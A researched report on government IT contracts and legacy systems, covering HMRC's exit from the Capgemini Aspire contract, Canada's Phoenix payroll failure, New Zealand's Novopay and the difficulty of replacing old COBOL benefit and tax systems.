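Capgemini beat EDS to win the first £4.1 billion of work but had no rival for most of the rest, because HMRC did not open any significant part of the contract to competition after 2004. HMRC blamed technical constraints, restrictions in the contract and new tax laws that left little time for a competition. It sometimes compared Capgemini's prices with those elsewhere, and found that it was paying above market rates.

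By March 2014 the major suppliers had made £1.2 billion in profit, 16% of what HMRC had paid them. This was more than double the profit in the 2004 model, mainly because HMRC had bought more than the model assumed, but also because the margin was higher. HMRC thought the margin was comparable with those on similar contracts, but few contracts were similar enough for a good comparison.

Changes to agreed work also added to the cost. HMRC and Capgemini altered the scope, timing or budget of more than 80% of projects after settling the commercial terms. The National Audit Office accepted that some change is part of good project management and that these changes usually reduced risk. But it considered the number of changes abnormal, and found that it made the suppliers very difficult to hold to account. For example, a supplier could not be held to its original deadline once both sides had agreed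 to move it.

HMRC got a reliable service for its money under the Aspire contract. From April 2008, 95% of its major projects went live without a serious incident. The average employee lost about 46 hours of work to IT failures in 2007–08 and six and a half in 2013–14. HMRC's operating costs fell by 30% over roughly the same period, and the National Audit Office considered Aspire's projects central to this. HMRC blamed its own processes for one of the worst failures, which came when it centralised its databases for PAYE, the system that collects income tax from wages. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called Aspire "an appropriate means" of handling HMRC's technical problems and limiting risk, but criticised HMRC for managing it without enough commercial rigour.

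### Rights traded for savings

The worst commercial decisions came when HMRC was short of money. Successive budget settlements required it to cut spending, so it asked its suppliers for savings and gave up contractual rights in return. The 2016 memorandum by the National Audit Office lists what changed in each round:

- In 2007 HMRC extended the contract by three years, to June 2017, and lost its right to withdraw services from it.
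- In 2009 it gave Capgemini and the subcontractors exclusivity, suspended its option to compare their prices with the market until 2011, and promised a minimum level of spending. It also excused Capgemini and Fujitsu from some of their obligation to share profits.
- In 2011–12 it recovered a limited right to withdraw services and hold competitions for them. Fujitsu kept its exclusivity, however, and both companies got further relief on profit sharing.

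HMRC estimated that its negotiations had saved £750 million by March 2014. If the suppliers made their usual 16% profit during the three-year extension, they earned about £370 million from it, so HMRC may well have saved more money than it gave up. But HMRC measured the savings partly against projections agreed during the negotiations, and a competition might have produced even lower prices.

The lost rights also mattered more together than they would have separately. HMRC could not threaten to take work elsewhere because it had lost the right to withdraw services, and it could not tell how much it was overpaying without price comparisons. Profit sharing would have returned some of the excess, but HMRC had weakened that too. The savings helped the budget immediately, but the harm from losing these rights became clear only when HMRC tried to leave. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee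 concluded in January 2015 that suppliers had "outmanoeuvred" HMRC at key moments.

### Three years to take over two subcontracts

In 2010 the Cabinet Office, which sets purchasing policy for central government, turned against long IT contracts with a single main supplier. HMRC accepted from 2011 that Aspire had to change. In January 2012 it reached a non-binding agreement with Capgemini to take over the subcontracts with Fujitsu and Accenture, but it made little progress in turning this into a contract. By July 2014 it had taken over neither subcontract. In the meantime it had held competitions for only 14 contracts outside Aspire, together worth £22 million a year, or 3% of Aspire's annual cost.

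HMRC also had no business case for replacing Aspire at that point, although the contract had only three years left. When the Public Accounts Committee asked what the change would cost, HMRC could not give even a range. At a hearing in October 2014, HMRC promised the committee that it would finish the negotiations by the end of the year. After intense bargaining, it took over the subcontracts on 1 January 2015. HMRC finished in under three months after failing to do so for almost three years, so a lack of urgency probably contributed to the earlier delay at least as much as the difficulty of the task did.

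### How another department's contract helped Capgemini

In December 2014 HMRC and Capgemini made a second non-binding agreement, under which HMRC would leave all Aspire services by June 2017. HMRC would take over some of them early, in stages, and buy replacements for the others. It planned to take on up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff.

The agreement lasted about two months. In February 2015, while HMRC and Capgemini were still working out the contract terms, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would extend a data-hosting contract with its own main supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The department wanted time to break the contract up without disrupting its services. But Capgemini saw this extension, and others it believed public bodies were planning, as evidence that the government had changed its position. It told HMRC that the December agreement was no longer balanced,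 and that it would release some services early only if HMRC extended others.

HMRC needed Capgemini's cooperation because it wanted to start taking services over before the contract ended in June 2017. It could have terminated the contract early, but it doubted it could afford the compensation. Waiting until June 2017 would have delayed its plans to modernise its systems. Its best threat was that Capgemini would have no work left after that date if it refused to cooperate. The threat was believable because the Cabinet Office had announced in January 2014 that departments would not extend IT contracts without a compelling case.

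HMRC's threat to let the contract end became much less credible once the Department for Work and Pensions had obtained an extension. If the need for a controlled exit was a compelling case for that department, Capgemini could expect HMRC to have one too. The Cabinet Office had also accepted, when the Public Accounts Committee questioned it, that extending Aspire would be better than risking a failure in tax collection. The Cabinet Office was right, but its admission must have made HMRC's threat even harder for Capgemini to believe.

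### Three business cases in a year

HMRC wrote three business cases between November 2014 and November 2015. Each extended more services than the last, and the third brought far fewer people in-house than the other two.

| Business case | Services extended | Staff brought in-house | Programme cost | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | None | 3,100 | £563m | £372m |
| May 2015 | Three, for one to three years | 3,100 | £557m | £492m |
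| November 2015 | Six, for three years | Far fewer, number undecided | £654m–£694m | £233m–£374m |

Capgemini's demands were only part of the reason for the changes. In July 2015 ministers approved the transfer of the first 228 people but told HMRC to come back with different options for everyone else. The following month Capgemini complained that negotiating a few services at a time had unsettled its staff and that some had left. It obtained a single agreement for all the remaining services. In November the government's spending review committed HMRC to saving £717 million a year by 2020 and collecting about £1 billion more in tax. Both depended on projects that needed the existing systems to keep working.

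Ministers approved the third business case in February 2016. It covered 2014–15 to 2021–22 and gave two sets of present-value figures, because HMRC had not yet decided how it would run its IT after 2020.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on supplier profits and overheads | £635m | £708m |
| Savings from better organisation | £226m | £262m |
| Other | £1m | −£2m |
| **Total savings** | **£862m** | **£968m** |
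| Programme costs | −£610m | −£576m |
| Allowance for pension and data-security risks | −£18m | −£18m |
| **Net present value** | **£233m** | **£374m** |

About three quarters of the savings came from no longer paying suppliers' profits and overheads on the services HMRC took over, and from paying less of them on the rest. HMRC would have to pay most of the costs before the savings reached their full level of around £200 million a year in 2020–21. On the lower estimate, there would have been no gain if the savings had fallen 27% short. But HMRC had already reduced its forecast by about 15% to correct for optimism, and the calculation included only two years of full savings, so the exit would be worth considerably more if they lasted longer.

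HMRC budgeted up to £700 million to leave Aspire, about what the contract cost each year. The budget covered assets HMRC had to buy back from suppliers, as well as staff, consultants and lawyers. About a quarter of it was an allowance in case the estimate was too optimistic. Another £100 million was for moving data off the suppliers' servers if a separate cloud-computing programme failed, so HMRC had some chance of spending less.

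The plan that HMRC dropped, the May 2015 option, had a higher net present value than the one it adopted. When HMRC updated the figures, the option's value rose to £565 million, between £191 million and £332 million more than the adopted plan's. Most of the gap came from the suppliers' profits and overheads, which HMRC would keep paying on the services it left with them.

HMRC argued that the lower risk was worth more than this, although it did not put a figure on it. The argument is strong, because losing less than 0.1% of one year's tax would have cost more than the whole difference between the plans. Government reviewers had examined the programme three times in 2015, and each time they rated successful delivery as in doubt. But HMRC chose to leave in phases after Capgemini had made a complete exit by 2017 harder to negotiate, so the lower-risk plan was partly a concession.

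### Hiring the supplier's people

HMRC set up a company, Revenue & Customs Digital Technology Services (RCDTS), to employ the staff it took over from suppliers. These staff knew old systems that few others understood, which made them attractive to other employers and hard to replace. On average, Capgemini's staff had higher pay than HMRC's own IT staff but less generous pensions, so the packages were worth about the same. HMRC expected to have to match their pay to keep them. Doing so inside the civil service might have led IT staff in other departments to ask for the same, and a separate company reduced that risk.

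HMRC also had to improve the skills of its existing IT staff. By April 2016 it had assessed 1,061 of them, around two thirds of the total, and found that on average they still had to become competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required. The biggest gaps included software development methods and business analysis. HMRC also needed a lot of outside help to become less dependent on its supplier. The programme needed about 240 full-time staff for the rest of 2016, and HMRC expected around 100 of them to come from the private sector. It also hired the consultancy Bain & Co to help it move to the new way of working, at an estimated cost of between £5 million and £20 million over three years.

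HMRC gave its own account of the result in *The Columbus Programme*, an entry on an OECD OPSI website where governments describe their innovations. Aspire formally ended on time, on 30 June 2017, without disrupting services or revenue. By then about 750 people had moved into RCDTS, roughly a quarter of the number originally planned, and HMRC had taken over about 250 contracts from suppliers. Tony Meggs, chief executive of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reviews major government projects, said in December 2016 that the programme had cost less than expected and delivered more.

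RCDTS closed after a little over seven years. It stopped trading in March 2023, after HMRC had reviewed how it bought technology (RCDTS, 2023). *HMRC adds 565 staff with ‘skills in short supply’* (Trendall, 2023) reports that 565 of RCDTS's 787 permanent staff became civil servants. The other 222 moved to Fujitsu and BT, both former Aspire suppliers, which also took over the help desk and network services. HMRC therefore kept most of the staff in-house, and for longer than the extended Aspire services were supposed to last.

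In RCDTS's final year, days with the most serious kind of outage in HMRC's IT rose from 15 to 31, and days with lesser incidents rose from 40 to 87. RCDTS judged its own work by these figures, but they cover HMRC's IT services as a whole, so they are weak evidence about the services RCDTS ran or the effect of closing it.

### Did the savings arrive?

HMRC said in its annual report that it saved more than £100 million in 2017–18 and was on track to save £200 million a year by 2020–21, according to Computer Weekly's *Flexible IT contracts generate savings for HMRC*. Two years later, in the summary of its 2019–20 accounts, HMRC still listed the £200 million as "expected".

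No public audit seems to have checked whether HMRC saved the full amount. The National Audit Office set out the forecast in 2016 but chose not to evaluate it. HMRC claimed in its entry for the OECD OPSI website that savings had already exceeded the cost of the programme by 2017. This is hard to reconcile with savings of just over £100 million in 2017–18 unless HMRC had spent only a small part of its budget or had saved a lot in earlier years.

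An auditor would also have trouble measuring the savings now. HMRC promised savings on a "like-for-like" basis, compared with what the same services would have cost under Aspire, but it has since replaced or changed many of those services. HMRC spent £3.8 billion on contracts with technology suppliers over about five years from 2020, including about £591 million awarded without competition, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK's HMRC has spent £3.8 billion with tech suppliers since 2020*. That averages about £760 million a year, slightly more than Aspire cost in 2014–15, but the total includes new work and the effect of inflation, so it doesn't show whether HMRC saved money.

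### The systems that stayed with Capgemini

The 2016 plan left some of the oldest tax systems with Capgemini until June 2020, and HMRC intended to shut them down during that time. But Capgemini's contract for them ran until June 2022, and HMRC then gave the company a new one worth £214.5 million, for three years with options for two more. HMRC's *Core Business Platform Support and Maintenance Services* (2022), the public notice of the award, lists the main systems for self-assessment tax returns, tax credits, debt management and inheritance tax among those covered.

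HMRC did not invite other bids. For systems about to close, it argued that only Capgemini, which had supported them for 18 years, knew them well enough to move the work safely to their replacements. The systems HMRC meant to keep depended on one another in complicated ways, and some used old technology that fewer and fewer people understood. HMRC planned to modernise these with Capgemini's help and then open them to competition.

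The argument is plausible, but nobody tested it, because no other company had the chance to bid. EDS presumably knew the Inland Revenue's systems best in 2003, and the department still replaced it. In 2022, however, many of the systems supposedly had only a few years left, which strengthened Capgemini's position.

HMRC expected to use less of the service each year as systems closed. Instead, in July 2025 it raised the contract's value to £321.8 million to pay for more closures and modernisation. The increase was exactly 50% of the original value, the most the procurement rules allowed without a new competition. Eight years after Aspire formally ended, HMRC still said that changing contractor was not technically feasible. The statement was partly a legal necessity, because the rules also required HMRC to show that economic or technical reasons prevented a change.

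HMRC's advance notice *Legacy* (2025) describes a further contract for retained services from July 2027 to June 2030, without naming a supplier. If HMRC keeps to those dates, it will still be paying for this kind of support 13 years after Aspire ended. The driver licensing agency left its own large IT contract more quickly.

Other Aspire suppliers have kept work in much the same way. The self-assessment system runs on a Fujitsu-owned platform, and in 2025 HMRC awarded Fujitsu a contract for it without competition, worth up to £71.5 million, according to the notice on Find a Tender. HMRC is trying to move the system to another platform before that contract ends. In 2022 Accenture won £70.4 million of work on the National Insurance and PAYE system, also without competition (Consulting Point, *Accenture wins £35m more UK tax work without competition*). That system may be the first of these to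 be opened to real competition, as HMRC asked other suppliers in January 2026 whether they would be interested in supporting it (*National Insurance & PAYE Service Support and Change*).

### New long contracts

In 2026 Capgemini also won new work at HMRC as lead supplier on a £600 million contract to replace the department's telephone helplines, according to *HM Revenue & Customs Awards Capgemini Contact Centre Contract*. ITPro's *HMRC continues digital transformation drive with Capgemini AI deal* reports that Capgemini will design and support the system, while the software company NiCE will provide an AI platform that answers some enquiries without staff and helps staff with others.

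This contract is much weaker evidence of lock-in than the 2022 one, because Capgemini had to win a competition for it. Its knowledge of HMRC may have helped, but HMRC may simply have preferred its offer. The risk of lock-in comes from what Capgemini will learn by running the new system, such as how taxpayers' enquiries reach the older systems behind it.

HMRC has moved away from the short contracts it wanted after Aspire. In its November 2015 business case, it aimed for new contracts of no more than three years, each worth less than £100 million, though it allowed for exceptions. The Public Accounts Committee doubted from the start that a £100 million limit was realistic for an organisation of HMRC's size. The Salesforce contract of October 2026 is worth up to 20 times that limit. According to the tender on Find a Tender, it has an initial term of ten years, with options to extend it to 15,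 so HMRC can at least decide in 2036 whether to continue.

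## What happens when the staff who knew the work have gone?

Throughout HMRC's exit from Aspire, some people still knew how the tax systems worked, though most of them worked for suppliers. The Canadian government put itself in a worse position by cutting, before its new payroll system was ready, the jobs of people who understood its pay rules. No supplier employed a team that could replace them.

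### A new pay centre and a new system

In 2009 Canada paid about 290,000 federal employees through a 40-year-old computer system. Some 2,000 pay advisers in 101 departments and agencies entered changes, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. The department in charge had described the system as "close to imminent collapse", and advisers were leaving at an above-average rate, according to *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study the government commissioned from the consultancy Goss Gilroy. Keeping the existing arrangement would therefore also have been risky.

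The department, now called Public Services and Procurement Canada, tackled both problems together. It moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where the Prime Minister had promised to replace jobs lost when the federal Firearms Centre closed. For the new pay system, called Phoenix, it chose PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, and hired IBM, the only bidder, to adapt it to the government's rules.

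The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer advisers. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2017) reports that the 46 departments eliminated about 1,200 adviser posts, while the Miramichi centre gained 460 adviser posts and 90 support posts. Officials have also put the loss at more than 700 posts, for example in testimony to Parliament (openparliament.ca). That figure is probably the same cut minus the new adviser posts in Miramichi.

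### Losing the advisers

Before pay services were centralised in Miramichi, each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' pay files. The plan assumed 200 after centralisation and 400 with Phoenix. But in July 2015, while still using the old software, advisers in Miramichi could handle only about 150 each. The Auditor General's report *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) attributes this largely to a lack of training and experience, since many of the old advisers had not moved to Miramichi.

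The centre was eventually to handle 184,000 files. If each adviser handled 150, it would have needed about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of posts the government was cutting. The executives in charge of Phoenix did not hire more advisers or revise the expected savings. They still expected the software to more than double each adviser's output.

Advisers had to work out which of about 80,000 pay rules applied to each person, as well as do the calculations. The rules came from more than 105 collective agreements and other contracts, and Goss Gilroy heard that a newcomer could need several years to master the work. Much of what experienced advisers knew was tacit, and the government made no formal arrangement for them to pass it on. Some of the project's executives nevertheless dismissed concerns by saying that they were simply "replacing a giant calculator".

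The timing of the cuts made the shortage worse. In October 2014, the government notified more than 700 advisers that they would be laid off from April 2016, so that it could start saving money in Phoenix's first year. Many looked for other jobs straight away, and unfinished work piled up before the new system arrived.

The notices also gave the project a deadline. Postponing the layoffs would have broken agreements with the unions unless the most senior officials obtained an exception. In January 2016 the department told the heads of other departments that a delay could leave it without enough money or advisers to keep the old system running. The staff cuts, which the government had made because it expected Phoenix to work, had become a reason to launch the system before it was ready.

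Less than two weeks before Phoenix launched on 24 February 2016, the consultancy Gartner warned that the system might not pay people accurately. Gartner recommended starting with departments that had simpler pay and running the old system alongside the new one. Running both would probably have taken more advisers than the government had left. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch.

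### From a late request to a wrong payslip

Acting pay, which goes to employees who temporarily fill in for a superior, shows how missing knowledge led to a backlog. Departments often requested it after the employee had started the temporary job. More than half of all federal pay transactions related to dates at least 60 days in the past, but Phoenix was designed to process changes as they happened. The executives had postponed the function for handling late acting-pay requests, and it was not available until March 2017.

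In the meantime, advisers had to process these requests by hand. An experienced adviser had a reasonable chance of getting one right, but many in Miramichi were new. Advisers often had to re-enter requests without knowing why Phoenix had rejected them. They also lost access to parts of the system for about half of their working days, because entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors.

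While a request waited, the employee's pay stayed wrong. Correcting it required another request, which joined the same queue, and late requests took more work than prompt ones. By June 2017, about a quarter of the requests in the queue were about acting pay.

| Date | Stage of the project | Requests waiting at Miramichi |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Hiring in Miramichi complete | 41,774 |
| January 2016 | Last month before Phoenix | 95,589 |
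| April 2016 | All departments using Phoenix | 206,223 |
| June 2017 | Fourteen months later | 494,534 |

The queue more than doubled in the year before Phoenix launched, so the new software could not have caused that increase. Some of it was work that departments transferred during the year, but the auditors also blamed centralisation. Advisers in Miramichi were already complaining of excessive workloads.

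Experienced staff could not make Phoenix work properly either. The 55 departments and agencies outside the pay centre kept their roughly 800 advisers, but errors increased across the whole government. About 30% of employees had a mistake in their pay in April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017 the government owed C$228 million to 51,000 employees and had overpaid another 59,000 by a total of C$295 million.

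### Cut testing and weak management

IBM adapted the Phoenix software, but the government managed the project, handled testing and training, and ran the pay centre with its own staff. Because the government lost much of its expertise through layoffs and relocation rather than outsourcing, the case is better evidence about losing experienced staff than about relying on a supplier.

Many of the worst decisions also had little to do with staffing. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the Phoenix project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". In 2012 IBM estimated that building Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved only C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions and cut back testing instead of asking for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled the only pilot because the system had serious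 defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. The auditors checked 81 functions that were in Phoenix when it launched. One in five had failed its tests, and the department had not retested them.

The department also made poor use of the expertise it still had. It never gave other departments a full list of what Phoenix would do, and it asked only six of them to join the final testing by pay advisers. Experienced advisers would probably have noticed that a system designed for prompt requests did not suit a government that usually sent them late. Keeping more of these advisers would have helped only if the executives had listened to them.

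### Rehiring and the cost of repair

The government soon had to replace the staff it had cut. By June 2017 the department had hired 90 more advisers for Miramichi, 315 for new pay offices around the country and 65 to process new collective agreements. It had also trained about 100 people, mostly from other departments. Other departments estimated they needed at least 820 more staff. In total, the government had added, or planned to add, close to 1,400 people to the 550 already in Miramichi. That was more than the 1,200 posts it had eliminated, though some of the new staff were temporary.

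Rehiring did not quickly restore the old level of service. The queue kept growing until January 2018, almost two years after the launch. Part of the delay came from training advisers, but the new staff also had to use a system that created extra work.

In 2017 the government expected to spend C$540 million over three years on repairs. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada thought this was too low and pointed to Queensland, Australia, where the health department had launched a faulty payroll system for 78,000 people in 2010. Repairing that system took more than 1,000 staff and contractors and cost over C$1.2 billion.

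The Canadian repairs have cost far more. The total had passed C$5 billion by June 2025, according to Alex Benay, a senior official at the department, in CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025). The budget for the whole change, including the pay centre, was C$298 million in 2009, revised to C$309.5 million in 2011. At C$70 million a year, the promised savings would take more than 70 years to cover C$5 billion.

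The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* gives a total of C$937.5 million for that year, but this includes some regular work that any payroll needs. An earlier estimate by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat better separates regular pay work from the extra spending. It put the annual cost of pay administration at C$160.0 million planned and C$326.6 million unplanned, so the government was paying about three times what it had intended. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from losing the advisers, because the same people were making up for both faulty software and missing knowledge.

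### Buying a replacement

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial product from an outside supplier. The ten-year contract, with a possible extension to 20, is worth almost C$351 million (GPA's *[Canada] Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation* (2025)). That is less than a tenth of the preliminary estimate for the whole project, which is more than C$4.2 billion. The estimate excludes what departments will spend on moving to the new system (Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026)). The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, called the figure "rough" and expected the final cost to be higher (Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026)).

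Only part of this is a cost of Phoenix's failure. Dayforce will also replace about 30 separate human resources systems, and the supplier of Phoenix's software could stop supporting it as early as 2036. Canada would have had to replace Phoenix eventually, though probably not so soon.

The old errors affecting employees could carry over into the new system. In September 2025 the backlog was 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 employees, and about two thirds of them were more than a year old. The department uses a different count, which includes requests that are not yet late. By that measure, 206,000 were waiting in March 2026, 65% below the 2018 peak, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

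The department puts pay accuracy at 98.4%, while the auditors found that 29% of employees had at least one error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. Both figures could be right, because if 1.6% of payments were wrong and the errors fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one in a year of 26 paydays.

The department has also begun to use AI to process requests. It expected an assistant called AIVA to support 160,000 transactions by June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). In the month to 25 March 2026, the pay centre still processed most transactions by hand, with 79,000 done that way and 25,000 through automation of all kinds.

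Officials now accept that the government cut its staff too early and, in 2016, had no workable way to return to the old system. In *Lessons learned and applied to HR and pay transformation*, Public Services and Procurement Canada plans a pilot with three organisations, a comparison of old and new pay over several pay periods, and a fallback to the existing systems if Dayforce fails. These are the right precautions, but the fallback will work only if enough people can still run Phoenix.

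In January 2026 the department shortened the schedule by three years, with every department now due to move by March 2031. This will reduce the cost of running two systems, but it leaves less time to test Dayforce and clear the backlog. The government has also made little progress in simplifying its pay rules, and by September 2025 it had not agreed further simplifications with the unions. Dayforce is therefore building extensions to handle the existing rules, at almost C$4 million a year. That is a small part of the project's cost, but somebody still has to understand the rules well enough to check the extensions.

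### New Zealand takes over its supplier's team

New Zealand had a similar payroll failure but resolved it differently. Its school payroll covers about 110,000 people at 2,500 schools, on 15 employment agreements (Eppel 2023, *Digital Government Case Studies*). The company Datacom ran the old system for the Ministry of Education. When the ministry looked for a new system in 2004, it meant to keep the service centres whose clerks handled schools' pay. But by the time the new system, Novopay, went live in August 2012, the supplier Talent2 was replacing the service centres as well as the software.

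Many teachers soon received the wrong pay. In an interview for an academic *Novopay case study*, a senior ministry executive summed up the project as "the triumph of hope over reality". The Ministerial Inquiry into the Novopay Project (2013) found many of the problems that Canada would have three years later. The pay rules had become too complicated, the software needed extensive changes, and the ministry and Talent2 were unprepared for the errors that followed (iStart's *Novopay inquiry results show catalogue of errors*). RNZ reported that the ministry also lacked the commercial experience to handle the contract. The old system had made mistakes too, so Novopay did not cause every error in teachers' pay.

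The government first considered going back to Datacom. Datacom still knew how to run a school payroll, and less than a year after Novopay's launch it could give a firm price for installing its own system. But it could not give one for reconciling the data that Novopay had produced in the meantime. It expected this to take "a very long time" and would not guess at the cost (IT Brief (2013)). The minister responsible, Steven Joyce, decided that changing back would exchange one set of risks for another, and let Talent2 keep the contract.

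In October 2014 the work passed to a new state-owned company, Education Payroll Limited. The company needed software that could pay teachers, and it needed people who knew how that software behaved, including the faults that had appeared since 2012. According to Computerworld, it continued to use Talent2's software, Alesco, and the ministry intended to keep the skills of Talent2's Novopay staff in the new company. The government avoided another change of system but still depended on Talent2's product.

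Under the original contract, Talent2 was to receive NZ$29.4 million to build Novopay and NZ$12.5 million a year to run it until 2018, Scoop reported. By 2013 the ministry's ten-year budget for the project had risen by NZ$23.9 million to NZ$206.4 million, excluding indirect costs to schools and departments. Another four years with Talent2 would have cost about NZ$50 million at the contract price. Taking the work back replaced those payments with the state company's own running costs, so the extra cost was the settlement and the transition, plus any increase in running costs.

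### Who still knew the work

When New Zealand took over its payroll, the people who ran it still worked at Talent2. They had spent two years dealing with the system and its faults, and the government could keep their knowledge by hiring them. In Canada, many of the experienced advisers had already retired, found other jobs or stayed behind when the work moved to Miramichi. The 800 advisers in departments outside the centre still knew the rules, but they had their own payrolls to run. The government had to train new people while employees waited for their pay.

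A few Canadian agencies could still use systems and knowledge they had kept. Statistics Canada used its existing pay system for the temporary staff it hired for the 2016 census. The prison service, Correctional Service Canada, adapted its own shift-work system to send data to Phoenix for more than 7,000 officers. Neither agency could avoid Phoenix entirely.

New Zealand also had an easier task. Its payroll was less than half the size of Canada's and covered far fewer employment agreements, and Talent2 had been repairing Novopay for two years before the state took over. The government kept the software, so it took back less than Canada would have by returning to its old system.

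Talent2 probably had less reason to resist than Capgemini did, because Talent2 had overspent on Novopay, whereas Aspire was profitable for its main suppliers. A supplier that is losing money on a contract may be glad to let its experts go.

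## Why are old COBOL systems so hard to replace, and does AI change that?

When Canada replaced its old payroll system, it also lost many of the people who understood the pay rules. Other governments have put off that risk by keeping their old systems, a few of which are about 60 years old. A legacy system is an old computer system that is still essential but hard to maintain, change or replace. Many legacy systems for tax, benefits and payroll are written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

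Finding out why an old COBOL program does what it does is much harder than learning to read the code. The program contains decades of decisions, and the agency may have no other record of some of them. The language is a fairly small part of the difficulty, because COBOL looks a lot like English and a good programmer can learn it.

### Law, code and a missing exception

A benefit system begins as a law that programmers turn into code. When the legislature changes an amount or adds a new kind of claimant, programmers add to the existing code. They can rarely delete much, because people with old claims often keep the old terms for life. Court rulings and clerks' workarounds lead to more additions. After 40 years, the code may be the most complete account of what the agency does.

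Many of these systems also work in batches. Computer time was scarce in the 1960s, so agencies collected each day's changes and processed them overnight in a fixed order. One program might record new earnings, a second recalculate payments using the first one's results, and a third print letters. The order can affect the result, so a new system that handles each change as it arrives may pay some people a different amount even if every formula is correct.

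An invented rule shows how an exception gets lost. Suppose that a law gives pensioners £40 a week if their weekly income is below £300. In 1987 a court rules that a small group of former miners must have a higher limit, £340. The computer record has no spare field to mark them, so clerks give them district code 99, which no real district uses, and a programmer changes the code:

```
IF DISTRICT = 99
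    MOVE 340 TO INCOME-LIMIT
ELSE
    MOVE 300 TO INCOME-LIMIT
END-IF
IF INCOME < INCOME-LIMIT
    MOVE 40 TO WEEKLY-PAYMENT
END-IF
```

Nobody updates the handbook, and the programmer retires. One of the miners has an income of £320 and still gets his £40. If a new team writes a replacement from the law and the handbook, he loses the money. If the team copies the program exactly, he may still lose it, because whoever transfers the data may notice that district 99 does not exist, take it for an error, and change it to the district where he lives.

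Even if the code and the data both survive, the agency won't know how to set the miners' limit when the legislature raises the general limit to £330. The miners' limit could stay at £340 or rise to £370, depending on what the court meant, and nobody at the agency remembers the case.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the exception. If one claimant in 50,000 has code 99, a random sample of 10,000 claims has about an 18% chance of including at least one. The agency would catch the error by running both systems on every claim, but someone would still have to work out which system was right.

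### Dependence without a supplier

Governments built many of these systems themselves, or own the code, so governments can be locked in without depending on a supplier. (HMRC is a mixed case, since Capgemini supports many of its old tax systems and Fujitsu owns the platform under one of them.) An agency that owns its system doesn't have to pay an exit fee or ask permission to leave. But if only a few people can change the program safely, the agency depends on them about as much as it would on an incumbent supplier, and they can retire at any time.

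The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stores and processes all individual tax data with the Individual Master File, which is more than 60 years old. Its programs are written in COBOL and assembly language, which lists a computer's individual operations and is much harder to read. The IRS planned to move the file to a new system, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), but abandoned the attempt in 2009, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. A successor project, CADE 2, has moved taxpayer data to modern storage.

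Moving the data first makes sense because it is usually easier than moving the rules. The IRS can check a copied record by comparing it with the original. A copied tax rule is harder to check because it has to give the right answer for combinations of circumstances that may not have come up yet.

Replacing the file is part of a much larger effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the plans for the IRS's 23 modernisation programmes as of September 2024. Most plans described the work and its milestones well, but of the fifteen programmes that had an old system to retire, only ten fully covered the retirement in their plans. An agency that builds a new system without retiring the old one has to maintain both.

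The IRS paused all 23 programmes in early 2025 to reconsider its priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government IT. That year, thousands of its staff resigned or retired early. In 2026 GAO warned that workforce problems threatened the agency's ability to prepare its systems for the tax season and implement changes in tax law.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the losses. But GAO found that parts of the IRS had also cut the staff who supported its use of AI, FedScoop reported. This looks a lot like Canada's mistake, because the IRS let experienced people go before it had anything that could do their work, though it may yet get more out of AI.

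### Unemployment claims in 2020

A legacy system can work well for years and then fail when the government needs to change it quickly. When the pandemic reached the United States, new unemployment claims rose within weeks from just over 200,000 a week to more than six million. States process these claims, and many were using systems that were decades old. In April 2020 Phil Murphy, the governor of New Jersey, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

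The states had to change their rules as well as handle more claims. Congress added $600 a week to everyone's benefit and created a separate programme for self-employed people, who had not been eligible before. Congress chose a flat sum partly because officials doubted that the states' systems could calculate a percentage of each person's former wages. As a result, many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned. Old software had limited the policies Congress could choose, an effect that would not appear in an IT budget.

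COBOL got more blame than it deserved, however. The historian Mar Hicks pointed out that New Jersey's worst breakdowns came from its claims website, which used the much newer language Java, while the COBOL programs behind it kept working. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, and the new one still failed badly. The economist Michael Navarrete did find longer delays in states that used COBOL, so age probably mattered too.

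### Social Security's plan to leave COBOL

The US Social Security Administration has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, one of the largest collections in government, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025). Current and former federal technologists say in The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* that this code belongs to more than 4,000 systems and changes every year with the law. A team that takes five years to replace a program therefore also has to reproduce five years of changes.

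In October 2017 the agency began a five-year plan to replace its core systems. GAO examined the plan for one of them and found no milestones for the whole effort and no account of what would happen to the leftover parts of the old system. In June 2020 the agency revised the plan, pausing some projects but continuing or expanding others, according to an audit by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young for the agency's inspector general. heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund* oversimplifies this when it says the plan ended in 2020 because of the pandemic.

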